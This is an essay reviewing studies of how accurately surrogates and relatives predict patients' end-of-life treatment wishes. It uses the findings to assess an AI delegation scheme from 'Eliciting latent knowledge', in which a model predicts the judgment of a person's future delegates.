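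Real data can be more lopsided. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in a paper also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 pairs of surrogates and patients in a Michigan emergency department, none of whose patients had come in with a stroke. In one scenario, the patients imagined having a stroke and chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Their surrogates then chose between the same options and rated how sure they were that the patient had made the same choice. The pairs agreed 96% of the time, but kappa was only 0.18.

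Of the 200 patients, 195 wanted the drug, so always answering "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates correctly predicted one of the five refusals. In each of the study's three other scenarios, always giving the patients' more common answer would also have been more accurate than the surrogates were.

Bryant and colleagues think kappa understates the agreement in these results. When almost everyone gives the same answer, random answers in the same proportions would match about 95% of the time, so a few disagreements are enough to make kappa low. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The researchers also calculated Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of patients and surrogates who say yes. For the clot-dissolving drug, this formula gives a chance agreement of about 5% instead of 95%, and AC1 is 0.96. In the invented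 example, p is 0.35 and AC1 is about 0.41, compared with a kappa of 0.30.

Their doubts are reasonable, but AC1 doesn't settle the matter. For a hospital that wants to know how often patients would get what they had chosen, 96% is the relevant figure. But it is very weak evidence that the surrogates knew anything about the particular patient. The low kappa gives some reason to doubt that they did, though with five refusals it is hard to conclude much either way.

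The measures give similar results where patients are more divided. The study's last scenario offered a choice between the standard drug and a clinical trial that would gradually assign more people to whichever treatment was doing better. About half of each group chose the trial. The pairs agreed 49% of the time, and both kappa and AC1 were slightly below zero. The surrogates' average certainty about the patient's choice had fallen only from 8.4 to 7.5 on a ten-point scale. Some of them may not have understood the trial.

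A recent Japanese study shows the same gap between percentages and kappa on broader questions. Hara, Ajitomi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, asked 218 patients which of 14 things mattered to them. Relatives and friends whom the patients had named to convey their wishes predicted the answers. Agreement on these items ranged from 56% to 89%, while kappa never rose above 0.32. (The study also compared six preferences about care, but there the relatives said what they themselves wanted for the patient, so those results don't measure accuracy.)

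For instance, 88% of the patients valued being able to manage daily life independently, but only 65% of the relatives predicted this, and agreement on that item was barely better than chance (kappa 0.03). Living longer mattered to 37% of patients, while 52% of relatives thought it did. Contrary to what the 2006 review found, these errors had a direction, with relatives overestimating the importance of survival and underestimating that of independence. The study covered only one hospital and used a questionnaire that had not been formally validated, and valuing a long life isn't the same as accepting a ventilator. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that surrogates' errors always cancel out.

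Chance agreement also makes it harder to compare the 79% accuracy for current health with the 58% for dementia. If nearly everyone wants treatment in their current health, surrogates will often be right without knowing much about the patient. One study in Clayton and colleagues' review recorded 99% accuracy for current health, which would be very surprising unless most patients gave the same answer. Some of the drop for dementia and stroke may therefore occur because patients disagree more about those conditions, rather than because their families know them less well.

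In the Swiss survey by Meier and colleagues, about 95% of respondents would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were incapacitated and unlikely to regain capacity. When asked for their partner's view on this, 81% of people got it right, which was the best result in the survey. Eight percent were wrong, and the rest said they had no idea. Guessing that every partner would forgo treatment would have been more accurate, since it would have been right about 95% of the time.

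### Weak points of the scenarios

How researchers count "I don't know" answers can shift measured accuracy by ten points or more. Moorman, Hauser and Carr (2007), in *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?*, studied 2,750 married couples in Wisconsin, mostly in their mid-sixties. The couples imagined a serious illness with a very low chance of survival, first with a clear mind but severe and constant pain, and then with little pain but limited ability to speak, walk or recognize others. With "I don't know" treated as missing data, spouses were right about their partners' wishes 74% of the time in the first scenario and 87% in the second.

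Clayton and colleagues list another analysis of 2,750 couples from the same research, which kept uncertain answers in the total and put accuracy at 62% in the pain scenario and 77% in the other. The uncertain answers explain almost all of the difference between the two sets of figures. In the pain scenario, 16% were uncertain, and 62 right answers out of the remaining 84 is 74%. In the other, 11% were uncertain, and 77 out of 89 is 87%. Spouses' accuracy can therefore look rather good or rather mediocre, depending on whether admitting to not knowing counts as a failure.

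Other researchers count "uncertain" as acceptance because doctors usually treat a patient who hasn't refused. This is a reasonable way to forecast what will happen in a hospital, but a poor test of how well surrogates know patients' wishes. If a father is unsure about a feeding tube, his daughter is marked right for predicting that he would want it and wrong for predicting that he would refuse, even though he has no settled wish. She gets the same credit for correctly predicting that he is unsure as for predicting that he wants the tube.

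The descriptions leave out details that affect people's answers. In the stroke scenario that Shalowitz and colleagues quote, which is much like the father's case, the doctor thinks recovery is "unlikely". A father might take that to mean one chance in five and his daughter one in a thousand, and they would then give different answers even if she understood his values perfectly. What happens to survivors matters at least as much as the odds of recovery. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a 2026 review, cites a survey in which most seriously ill patients would not choose treatment if it meant surviving with severe functional or cognitive impairment. If a scenario doesn't mention impairment, the patient and surrogate each have to guess about it.

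Clearer descriptions may help surrogates predict patients' choices. Clayton and colleagues include an experiment with 14 pairs in which some surrogates watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia and others only heard a description. All of those who watched the video predicted their own patient's choice correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard the description. This is weak evidence, because each group had only about seven pairs and there were only three options to choose from.

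A study's design affects how accurate its surrogates are. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites an earlier review that found better accuracy when the scenarios were more extreme, when people had to choose one answer or the other, and when researchers explicitly told families to use substituted judgment. Real decisions are usually less clear-cut. A patient with pneumonia and moderate dementia isn't an extreme case, and the family can often ask for a few days of treatment to see whether it helps, whereas Moorman's couples could only choose between continuing all treatment and stopping everything that prolonged life. Emergencies are an exception, because the real choice can be just as limited. Bryant and colleagues also gave no "undecided" option, but they point out that real stroke patients don't get one.

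The people in these studies may also be unusual. Most earlier researchers recruited through clinics and told people the topic in advance, which Moorman and colleagues suspect attracts people who have already made plans. Their own couples came from a long-running survey about many subjects, which avoids that problem, but nearly all were white, and at least one partner in each couple had finished high school. Surrogates at a bedside may also not be trying to predict what the patient would want, which is the task in the experiments. In one study cited in the life-story paper, 78% of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to their preferences.

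None of this shows whether the real figure is higher or lower than 68%. Facing the actual illness, with a doctor to explain it, the daughter might predict better than she would from three sentences on a form, or she might do worse because she is exhausted and frightened. Nobody can check, because the only answer to compare hers with is the one her father gave earlier, when he was comfortable, about something he had never been through. He might have answered differently a year later, so some of her apparent errors could come from his changes of mind.

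A correct prediction doesn't guarantee that patients get the treatment they want. The 2026 review of very old patients cites a study in which care orders in the medical record matched patients' own stated preferences only 30.2% of the time.

### Predicting a delegate in place of asking one

In the delegation scheme, predictions by the AI, M, stand in for the judgment of Ruth's later delegates, just as the daughter's guess stands in for her father's. The medical studies give a sense of how hard such predictions are. Even after decades together, spouses make many mistakes when predicting each other's answers to questions with two options, and mostly don't realize it. The 68% figure is not an estimate of M's accuracy, because M differs from a spouse answering questions over the phone and might predict far better than any person.

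How much this matters depends on what M has to predict. Nearly everyone would rather eat than go hungry, so M can predict that tomorrow's Ruth would too without knowing anything about her. Whether a patient wanted the drug was a similar question, since 195 of 200 did. *Eliciting latent knowledge* relies on such questions as far as it can. The paper predicts that M will follow the long series of delegates about as well as a power-seeking AI follows future copies of itself. According to the paper, the only extra work is understanding people's local preferences, meaning what they count as safe and how they want to change.

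People probably agree on a good deal of what counts as safe, but they agree much less about how they want to change. On that question, M would need to know about Ruth in particular, as the surrogates needed to know about the five patients who refused the drug. M could score well overall and still do poorly on such questions, so anyone testing M should look separately at the cases where Ruth differs from most people.

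The lower accuracy for dementia and stroke is also a concern, since each handover takes M further from the life Ruth has now. It is not clear why surrogates do worse on those conditions. They may know less, in which case M might lose track of what Ruth would think, or patients may disagree more, in which case knowing what people generally think would help less.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* contains a partial safeguard, though one meant to counter manipulation rather than bad prediction. In its example, a person watches a ten-second advertisement, carefully designed by someone who wants the world full of paperclips, and five years later decides that paperclips are wonderful. The person can't see anything wrong with how they reached that view. But M can consider many other futures that looked equally good beforehand but had different advertisements, and in almost all of them the person thinks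 the paperclips are a bad idea. M then gives more weight to the usual conclusion than to the odd one.

The same averaging would dilute a mistake that M made about only one possible Ruth, but not one that M made about all of them. If M consistently thought Ruth cared more about survival and less about independence than she does, as the Japanese relatives did with the patients, the average would have the same error.

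The researchers see a related problem with unfamiliar conditions. Suppose people slowly lose their reason in any atmosphere except the normal one. If M considered many possible atmospheres and went by the most common result, it would conclude that proper reflection leads people to lose their reason. The researchers propose that M favor conditions close to those people are adapted to, and move away from them slowly. That would also help M predict patients' wishes if M, like human surrogates, predicts best when conditions are close to the patient's present life.

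Ruth could test some of M's work by having it predict on Monday what she will say on Tuesday, then checking the prediction. But a good score would be equivalent to the 79% for current health, and she couldn't run the same test on a delegate ten years away.

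## Why surrogates get it wrong and what has been tried

A daughter deciding what her father would want can draw on what she knows about him and on what she would want in his place. Her own wishes are easier to consult, and much of the research on surrogates' mistakes is about how heavily surrogates rely on their own wishes.

### Reading one's own wishes into someone else

In *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments*, Fagerlin et al. (2001) asked surrogates to predict a patient's choices, as is usual in these experiments, and also to say what they would want for themselves in the same scenarios. Sixty college students made predictions about a parent, and surrogates chosen by 361 elderly outpatients made predictions about those patients. The predictions were closer to the surrogates' own wishes than to the wishes of the people they were trying to predict,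 which psychologists call projection.

Most wrong predictions came from surrogates projecting their own wishes onto the patient, but projection also produced many right ones. Surrogates were right more often when their prediction matched their own wishes than when it didn't.

Whether projection helps depends on how alike two people are. Suppose a surrogate falls back on her own answer in a share w of cases and otherwise uses what she knows about the patient. If she and the patient want the same thing in a share s of cases, and her knowledge alone would be right in a share k, then on average

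accuracy = w × s + (1 − w) × k

If k = 70% and w = 50%, a surrogate who agrees with the patient on 90% of choices is right 80% of the time, ten points more than she would be by knowledge alone. If she agrees with the patient on only half of them, she is right 60% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, projection gives the wrong answer whenever she and the patient differ, so its errors affect patients whose wishes are unlike their family's.

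The 2,750 Wisconsin couples were alike enough for projection to work well. Moorman and colleagues found that both partners wanted the same thing for themselves in 71% of couples in the pain scenario and 87% in the other. If people had predicted that their partner wanted whatever they wanted themselves, they would have been about three percentage points less accurate than they actually were in the pain scenario and just as accurate in the other.

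The same researchers estimated how strongly people's underlying preferences shaped their answers. Those preferences correlated 0.85 with what people said they wanted for themselves and 0.74 with what they said their spouse wanted. People's answers for their spouse therefore reflected their own preferences nearly as strongly as their answers for themselves did.

Projection can happen in two ways. People may assume that someone close to them thinks as they do. They may also misjudge what they themselves would want when seriously ill, and then attribute the same wishes to the other person. A healthy woman who can't imagine wanting to live bedridden may be wrong about what she would want, and therefore about what her husband would want. The Wisconsin survey can't separate these causes, and both may contribute. A remedy for the first may not fix the second. If the husband explains how his views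 differ from hers, she may stop assuming that they agree, but he is healthy too and may be no better at imagining the illness.

Surrogates might also predict the choice they want the patient to make, which may differ from what they would want for themselves. Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, examined surrogates who had wrongly predicted the wishes of seriously ill hospital patients. Of the 144 who were wrong about resuscitation, 62.5% had predicted the choice they wanted the patient to make. The figure was 88.4% among the 294 who were wrong about whether the patient would rather extend life or relieve pain.

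The resuscitation figure is weak evidence, since with two options a surrogate's wish could match her prediction about half the time by chance. The other figure is too high for chance to explain, but the surrogate's prediction could be influencing her wish, rather than the reverse. A wife who wrongly believes that her husband wants comfort above all may want comfort for him because of that belief.

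Surrogates do know something about the individual patient. In *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*, both members of 90 family pairs ranked 47 statements about the end of life by priority, first for themselves and then as they thought their relative would. The predicted rankings correlated 0.68 with people's own rankings and 0.42 with their relatives' actual rankings. After the researchers statistically removed the influence of people's own rankings, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.26.

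Even someone who knows a partner's values may fail to predict the partner's choice. When Batteux and colleagues interviewed twelve older couples, most participants said they would rather die than live with severe impairment, and they knew their partner felt the same. But people differed over how much risk of impairment they would accept for a chance of recovery. One would accept a 10% chance of recovery, another wanted at least 50%, and a third wanted 80% or 90%. The researchers suspect that partners often understood each other's values but misjudged what chance of recovery the other would require.

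### Predicting one thing and deciding another

A surrogate can predict correctly and still choose something else. The interview study didn't include separate predictions, but a follow-up experiment by the same team, published first, did. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) recruited 153 people in Britain, aged 18 to 80, who were in relationships. Participants imagined the same kind of emergency, in which treatment would either restore the patient's health or leave them bedbound or unaware. In random order, they decided for themselves, decided for their partner, and predicted what their partner would choose.

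On average, people predicted that their partner would require about the same chance of recovery to accept treatment as they would themselves. When deciding for their partner, they accepted treatment at a chance about five percentage points lower than that prediction.

That gap is modest. Predictions correlated with decisions at 0.86, and they still helped explain decisions after the researchers controlled for what people wanted for themselves. Most people seem to have started from their prediction and then leaned toward keeping their partner alive. The study can't show whether this made their decisions less accurate, because the researchers had no answers from the partners to compare them with.

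The interviews suggest some reasons why surrogates lean toward more treatment. One woman would accept worse odds for her husband than she thought he would accept for himself, because "I don't want to lose him". Another participant said, "I wouldn't want to be the one to say 'no'." But others sometimes leaned toward less treatment, because caring for a severely impaired partner would be too much for them and the family.

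Some surrogates don't try to follow the patient's wishes. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers asked 26 experienced surrogates about software that would estimate what a patient wants. Five said they wouldn't use it because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, took the guesswork out of many of their scenarios. They described an unconscious 85-year-old to 1,445 American adults and asked whether the patient's spouse should choose life-extending treatment or comfort care. In about half of the scenarios, the patient had stated a preference in writing while healthy. The respondents didn't always follow it:

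| Patient's condition | Overruled a request for comfort care | Overruled a request for life-extending treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 9% | 27.5% |
| Permanently bedridden, mind intact | 23% | 8% |

Respondents in these scenarios didn't have to predict anything. They mostly did as the patient asked, but were more willing to overrule requests they probably thought unwise. When the patient had been unsure, respondents tended to choose what they would want for themselves. But they were judging a stranger's case, and might decide differently for their own husband or wife.

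Overruling the patient is a mistake under substituted judgment, but not necessarily under the English best-interests test.

### How the decision affects surrogates

Making these decisions is hard on surrogates. Wendler and Rid reviewed 40 studies in 2011, most of which surveyed surrogates several months to years after the decision. According to Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate*, the review found that at least a third of surrogates suffered emotionally from making the decision. They most often reported stress, guilt, and doubt about whether they had made the right choice. Nine of the studies also found benefits, such as satisfaction at having helped.

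Distress can't be the main explanation for surrogates' errors in the experiments. The Wisconsin couples made the usual mistakes while answering telephone questions about an imaginary illness, and people whose spouse had a serious illness were neither more nor less accurate than the rest. Distress could still affect real decisions. Some of the people Batteux and colleagues interviewed expected emotion to make it even harder to refuse a life-saving treatment at the bedside.

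In Wendler and Rid's review, knowing which treatment fitted the patient's preferences was the factor that most often eased the surrogate's burden. But a surrogate can be confident and wrong. In the 2019 experiment, people who had discussed the end of life with their partner tended to feel they knew the partner's wishes, and people who felt this were more confident in their decisions. Neither the discussions nor the confidence made them more likely to choose what they predicted their partner would choose.

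### Talking about it beforehand

If surrogates fill gaps in what they know with their own wishes, patients could try to fill those gaps in advance. Ditto et al. (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, tested this with 401 outpatients aged 65 or older, each with a surrogate the patient had chosen. They randomly assigned the pairs to five groups. In the control group, surrogates predicted whether the patient would want each of four treatments in nine illnesses. In the other four, the patient completed an advance directive, and the surrogate read it before predicting. Two of these groups used a directive about specific medical scenarios, and two used one about general values. In one group of each kind, the pairs also discussed what the patient had written.

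None of this significantly improved accuracy for any illness or treatment. In their 2006 review, Shalowitz and colleagues put surrogates' accuracy in the trial at 71% with discussion and 74% without. But among pairs in which the patient had not completed a directive before the study, the discussions left people more comfortable and with a stronger sense that the surrogate understood the patient.

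Matheis-Kraft and Roberto tried something similar with older women and their relatives, having only some pairs discuss the woman's values before the relative predicted her choices. The 2006 review reports accuracy of 58% with the discussion and 64% without it. Clayton and colleagues describe accuracy as higher with the discussion, so the study is weak evidence for either view.

Studies without random assignment sometimes find that surrogates who have talked with the patient beforehand predict more accurately. Clayton and colleagues list one such study from 1994, by Sulmasy and colleagues. But families who talk about dying may also be closer, or may agree more to begin with. The much larger Wisconsin survey found no such link. About half of the people whose wishes were being predicted had discussed them with their spouse, and those spouses were no more accurate than the others and projected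 their own wishes just as much.

Discussions led by a clinician may work better. Moorman and colleagues cite a successful example from 2005 in which a health care provider guided the conversation with patients about to have major surgery. In a 2022 trial, *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, patients and caregivers based their conversation on an advance directive form. Agreement between them stayed the same or improved on all 12 questions. In the control group, it improved on three and fell on six.

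The improvement in the physician-led group was not statistically significant. The result of 12 out of 12 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same pairs answered every question, so one good conversation could shift several answers at once.

It isn't clear why talking usually helps so little. Moorman and colleagues suspect that surrogates' own preferences override what they have heard, and that the information goes out of date. The number of situations to discuss may also matter. A couple facing one operation can discuss its likely complications, while the pairs in the 2001 trial had to consider nine illnesses. That might explain why the surgical discussion worked, but it is a guess based on two trials.

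### Deciding as a family

Several relatives together may know more than any one of them. *Surrogate Decision Making* (Frey, Hertwig and Herzog, 2014) tested this with 64 families in Switzerland. One randomly chosen member of each family played the patient and answered 24 questions, such as whether they would want antibiotics for pneumonia while in a persistent vegetative state. The other members, about three per family, predicted the answers separately, then discussed the questions and had to agree on a joint prediction. The researchers also worked out the majority vote among the separate predictions.

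| Who made the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The surrogate the patient chose | 68% |
| The relative the law would assign | 70% |
| A family member picked at random | 67% |
| The family, after discussion | 71% |
| The family, by majority vote | 72% |

These differences are too small to rank the methods. If relatives made their mistakes independently, voting should have done better than it did. Three people who are each right 67% of the time would produce a correct majority in

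0.67³ + 3 × 0.67² × 0.33 ≈ 0.75

or about 75% of cases. The families reached 72%, and they needed help from a rule about ties. About 17% of the votes were tied, and the researchers counted those as refusals because they expected surrogates to overestimate how often patients want treatment. Counting ties as acceptances would have lowered accuracy by about seven points.

Relatives share much of their information, and probably many of their misconceptions. A vote can also override the one person who knows the answer, such as a wife whose husband told only her that he would never want a feeding tube.

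The Swiss surrogates tended to overestimate patients' wish for treatment. On average, they were right 85% of the time in scenarios where more than two-thirds of patients wanted treatment, and 70% of the time where more than two-thirds refused it. The 2006 review, by contrast, found no consistent direction in surrogates' errors. The British experiments also found a lean toward treatment, although they measured decisions, not predictions.

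In scenarios that divided the patients more evenly, average accuracy was only 60%. Only family discussion and voting clearly did better than chance in those scenarios. Groups may therefore have an advantage in the hardest cases, but eight scenarios and 64 families are a small sample.

A better argument for involving the family is that people like the idea. Frey and colleagues asked 668 other people to rank six ways of making the decision. They ranked a surrogate chosen by the patient first, followed by a family discussion and then a family vote. All three ranked above a relative assigned by law, although in the small group of older participants the differences below first place were not clear. Since families predict about as well as single surrogates, letting them share the decision doesn't seem to reduce accuracy.

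### Letting patients choose

People prefer a surrogate they have chosen, but chosen surrogates don't seem to be more accurate. The 2006 review found 69% accuracy for chosen surrogates and 68% for next of kin, and the Swiss results are similar. In the Wisconsin survey, formally appointed spouses were no more accurate than other spouses and relied just as heavily on their own preferences.

One reason is that patients often choose the person the law would have assigned. In most US states, a married patient's default surrogate is the spouse, and most married older adults who appoint a surrogate choose their spouse. In the trial by Ditto et al., 62% of the chosen surrogates were spouses and 29% were children.

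That can't be the whole explanation, because the chosen and legal surrogates were the same person in only 41% of the Swiss cases. The two-point difference in accuracy must come entirely from the other 59%, where the legal surrogate was about 3.4 points more accurate (2 ÷ 0.59). A difference that size could easily be chance, but it doesn't suggest that patients had chosen a more accurate surrogate.

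Patients may not have had anyone better to choose. A family member picked at random was right 67% of the time, nearly as often as the chosen surrogate. If everyone in a family is about equally accurate, even an excellent judge of people gains little by choosing among them.

Patients may also want things other than accuracy from a surrogate. Moorman and colleagues point out that some people appoint one because they would rather not make the decisions themselves. Such a patient may care more about trusting her surrogate than about whether the surrogate can predict her answers.

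A patient who does want the best predictor may have trouble telling who that is. In the life-story study, spouses were the most confident surrogates and siblings were the least. But siblings correctly predicted which outcomes their relative would find acceptable 67% of the time, compared with 55% for spouses and 35% for parents and children, so choosing by confidence would have led people to the wrong relative. The participants were only 35 years old on average, however, so these results aren't a good enough reason for an elderly patient to choose a sibling over a spouse.

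Nicholas and colleagues suggest a more practical rule, which is to choose someone whose own treatment preferences are similar to the patient's. This makes sense if surrogates rely heavily on their own answers, because then s in the formula matters more than k. Similarity is also fairly easy to check, since a father can ask each of his children what they would want for themselves and see whose answers are closest to his. None of these studies tested whether patients who choose this way get more accurate surrogates, but the rule at least makes use of projection, which a discussion has to overcome.

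### Ruth's choice of delegate

The delegation scheme needs Ruth to pick a good delegate, and patients' choices of surrogates are a discouraging precedent. But choosing helps only if the candidates differ and the chooser can tell which is better. The Swiss relatives differed so little on average that their results are weak evidence of whether people can recognize a good surrogate when the differences are large.

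Ruth has many more candidates than a patient does, since each world M is considering may contain a different version of her. Some of them may have been threatened or deceived by the time she has to choose. The more the candidates differ, the more her choice matters.

Ruth also has better means of finding out about the candidates. A patient often has little more than his daughter's assurance that she knows what he would want, although he could test her with the researchers' questionnaire. Ruth can question M and, if the scheme's main assumption holds, get honest answers. That should help her reject a candidate who has been drugged, but it helps less when she has to decide which of two healthy, free candidates has wiser judgment.

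The delegate is supposed to use her own judgment, so projection isn't a fault in her. But Ruth might project by assuming that the delegate shares her values. She would usually be right if the delegate is her own self tomorrow, as the Wisconsin spouses were when they assumed that their partner agreed with them. The assumption is riskier if the delegate is another person. A patient's rule of choosing someone with similar preferences would defeat the purpose if Ruth wants a wiser delegate who may come to disagree with her.

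A friend who takes over Ruth's judgment might also see her job as deciding on Ruth's behalf rather than predicting what Ruth would choose. People in the British experiment chose differently for a partner than they predicted the partner would choose. If the friend does this too, M would have to predict what she would actually decide, not just what she believes Ruth wants.

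## When people prefer another's decision to their own

In the accuracy experiments, surrogates scored lower whenever their choices differed from what the patient wanted. This scoring assumes patients want others to follow their stated wishes. Suppose the father had told his daughter before his stroke that he would never want a ventilator, and she now thinks another two weeks on one is worth trying. He may have meant his words as an order, or only as something for her to consider.

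Leeway is permission a patient gives a surrogate to depart from the patient's stated wishes. It usually isn't needed. *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to act as Surrogates* points out that things go smoothly when nobody disputes who should decide and the decision seems to fit both the patient's wishes and interests. Leeway matters when the surrogate, such as the patient's daughter, disagrees with what the patient said.

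### Whose word should win

In 1992, Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want to stay on dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway the patient's doctor and surrogate should have to override that answer if doing so would be in the patient's best interests. About 39% said none, 19% a little, 11% a lot, and 31% complete leeway. So most patients would give others at least a little leeway to override an answer they had just given. But the question assumed that overriding it would be in their best interests. Patients who doubted their surrogate's judgment of those interests might have given less leeway without that assumption.

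In *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions*, Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues (2000) used data from two American hospital projects, HELP, which covered older patients, and SUPPORT, which covered seriously ill adults. Patients were asked whether, if they lost capacity, they would want doctors to follow their stated resuscitation preferences or would want their family and physician to decide. In HELP, 71% of 513 patients preferred to leave the decision to family and physician, as did 78% of 646 in SUPPORT. Kim and Kjervik (2005), in *Deferred decision making*, found a similar share (77%) among 362 seriously ill patients in pain, but their data also come from SUPPORT, so this isn't independent confirmation.

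These figures combine "family and physician" into one option, so a woman in SUPPORT or HELP who wanted her husband to decide without the doctor had no way to say so. Many patients would separate the two. In *Dialysis patients' preferences for family-based advance care planning* (1999), 91% of patients wanted to include their family in future discussions about end-of-life care, and only 36% wanted to include their physicians. The patients were most comfortable with laws that let the family decide.

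Patients who didn't want resuscitation were more likely to hand over the decision, even after Puchalski and colleagues controlled for other factors. This is odd, because a patient who refuses treatment seems to have a lot to lose if someone overrules her. Perhaps these patients expected their families to refuse too, or worried that their own refusal would turn out to be wrong. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

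Deference was much less popular in a small Canadian study, *Using a self-directed workbook to support advance care planning* (Sussman, Kaasalainen and colleagues, 2021). Forty-four care-home residents rated how involved they wanted their loved ones to be, on a five-point scale between two statements. About 48% chose a point at or next to "Do exactly what I've said, even if it makes them uncomfortable". Only 23% were at the other end, "Do what brings them peace, even if it goes against what I've said".

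Care-home residents differ from hospital patients in many ways, but the wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap. The American patients could let people who might know better when the time came decide for them, while the Canadian residents could only give up their own wishes for their family's peace of mind. Someone could easily agree to the first and refuse the second.

Other evidence fits the view that many patients don't want tight control, but adds little precision. Hawkins and colleagues found in 2005 that few of the older adults they interviewed wanted to specify treatments, and that most preferred to state general values and leave their surrogate some leeway. The 2026 review *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* combined four studies and estimated that 54% of patients preferred a surrogate to decide. The confidence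 interval runs from 17% to 90%, and excluding one unusual study raises the estimate to 71%. The reviewers also seem to have counted patients who had only named a surrogate, which doesn't show that those patients preferred the surrogate's decision to their own.

If many patients grant leeway, it is hard to tell when a surrogate has acted wrongly. *Surrogate Selection* (2010), a law article, lists patients' wish to give surrogates discretion as one reason hospitals often can't show that a surrogate has departed from the patient's wishes. A daughter who keeps her father on a ventilator he said he didn't want may be betraying him or using the discretion he gave her, and nobody can be sure which unless someone asked him how much leeway she should have.

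### Patients who can still decide

Some patients hand over decisions they are able to make themselves. In a 1992 study, Degner and Sloan asked 436 people with newly diagnosed cancer what role they wanted in choosing their treatment, and 59% wanted their doctor to decide. Of 482 members of the public, 64% thought they would want to choose for themselves if they got cancer. Healthy people may overestimate how much they will want to make the decision, although the two groups differed in other ways, including age.

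People can want a say without wanting to make the decision. Levinson and colleagues reported in 2005 that, of 2,765 American adults surveyed, 96% wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinion, but 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* reviews a study that quotes a patient with heart failure who wanted to influence the decision about resuscitation only while "in full possession of my faculties".

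These results make it less likely that people defer only in reaction to losing capacity. A man who lets his cardiologist choose his drugs is following a habit when he lets his wife decide whether to continue his life support. But deferring while awake is a much smaller commitment, because he can still question the cardiologist, change his mind or find another doctor, none of which he can do in a coma.

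### East and Southeast Asia

*Asian patients' perspectives on advance care planning* (Martina, Geerse and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 studies of seriously ill patients. In the studies that asked who should be the main decision-maker in planning future care, 51% to 95% of patients named themselves, alone or together with family or doctors, while 5% to 31% wanted the family or doctor to take the lead. Doctors and researchers often describe medical decisions in East and Southeast Asia as family decisions, but these patients' preferences were more mixed.

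Six results in the review compare patients who wanted to decide together with others and patients who wanted to decide alone:

| Patients | Decide together | Decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 61% | 33% |
| South Korea | 67% | 27% |
| China | 48% | 26% |
| Hong Kong | 71% | 21% |
| Hong Kong, older people with serious illnesses | 14% | 55% |
| South Korea, older people with serious illnesses | 32% | 39% |

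The two Hong Kong results differ from each other far more than the results from the first four places do, so knowing where patients live is a poor substitute for asking them. The questions were also about planning while the patient can still take part, so they don't show what these patients would want if they became unconscious and their family disagreed with the plan.

For *Family dynamics in a multi-ethnic Asian society*, Ozdemir, Jafar and colleagues (2019) interviewed 151 kidney patients in Singapore aged 65 or over, each with a family caregiver. When asked who should make final decisions about their care, 38% of the patients wanted to decide alone, 36% wanted to share the decisions, and 26% wanted to leave them entirely to family, doctors or both. Twice that last share of Americans in Levinson's survey would leave final decisions to their doctor. The questions differed too much for a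 fair comparison, but the results don't support the idea that Americans insist on deciding and Singaporeans don't.

Some of the patients had less control over decisions than they wanted, and others had a role they would rather have given up. Only 27% usually decided alone, which was fewer than wanted to. But 83% had some part in final decisions, while only 74% wanted one.

Ozdemir and colleagues also had patients and caregivers choose separately between hypothetical treatments, then brought each pair together to settle their disagreements. The pairs settled on the patient's choice half the time and the caregiver's 32% of the time, and otherwise reached no agreement. They settled on the patient's choice more often if the patient had a job or had said they wanted to make final decisions alone.

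Patients and caregivers were more likely to disagree when the caregiver chose the more expensive treatment. The researchers had expected this because patients might not want to be a financial burden. If that is the reason, it is hard to say whose choice better represents the patient. A mother who turns down dialysis to save her son money has expressed a real preference, but he may be right that she would accept it if it were free.

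Patients may also defer because nobody gives them an alternative. In a survey described in *Chinese oncologists’ knowledge, attitudes and practice towards palliative care*, 53% of the doctors said they would follow the patient's wishes if patient and family disagreed. Only 38% would support the patient's earlier wishes against the family once the patient had lost the capacity to decide. Patients of the other doctors might reasonably conclude that objecting has little point, and a researcher could easily mistake their deference for a preference.

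### Why people defer

Interviews show better than surveys what patients are thinking when they hand over a decision. *Experiences of Older Adults with Frailty Not Completing an Advance Directive* (Wan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) analyzes recorded conversations in which nurses in Hong Kong discussed future care with 22 frail older people who then decided not to write a directive.

Some people trusted another person's judgment. An 89-year-old man would let his doctor decide "because I trust him". Others thought it was too early to know what they would want. A 78-year-old woman found it hard to state a preference because her health might change. Several studies in the review by Martina and colleagues report the same worry about planning for an unpredictable illness.

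An 81-year-old man wanted his son to decide when the time came, because he thought his children would be heartbroken to see him on life support. Other people found the subject unpleasant. A 70-year-old said it gave him a headache, and leaving the decision to someone else is one way to avoid thinking about it.

Finally, some people think the decision should belong to their family. This motive is harder to isolate, because people who think this usually also trust their family and want to spare them pain. The dialysis patients who were most comfortable with laws giving their family authority may have had any of these reasons.

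The directive in Wan's study only allowed people to refuse life-sustaining treatment. A man who wanted doctors to try everything had no reason to sign it, so not everyone who declined was deferring to someone else. The interviews are useful for identifying why people declined, but not for estimating how common each reason was.

Patients' motives for deferring imply different things about the surrogate. A patient who trusts her daughter's judgment, or wants to wait for facts that only her daughter will have, is treating her daughter as a better judge than she is today. Evidence that her daughter misunderstands her would be a reason to reconsider. A patient who wants to spare her daughter guilt, avoid a painful subject or respect the family's role has reasons that don't depend on how well her daughter judges. Those reasons would still hold if she learned that her daughter's predictions were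 no better than chance.

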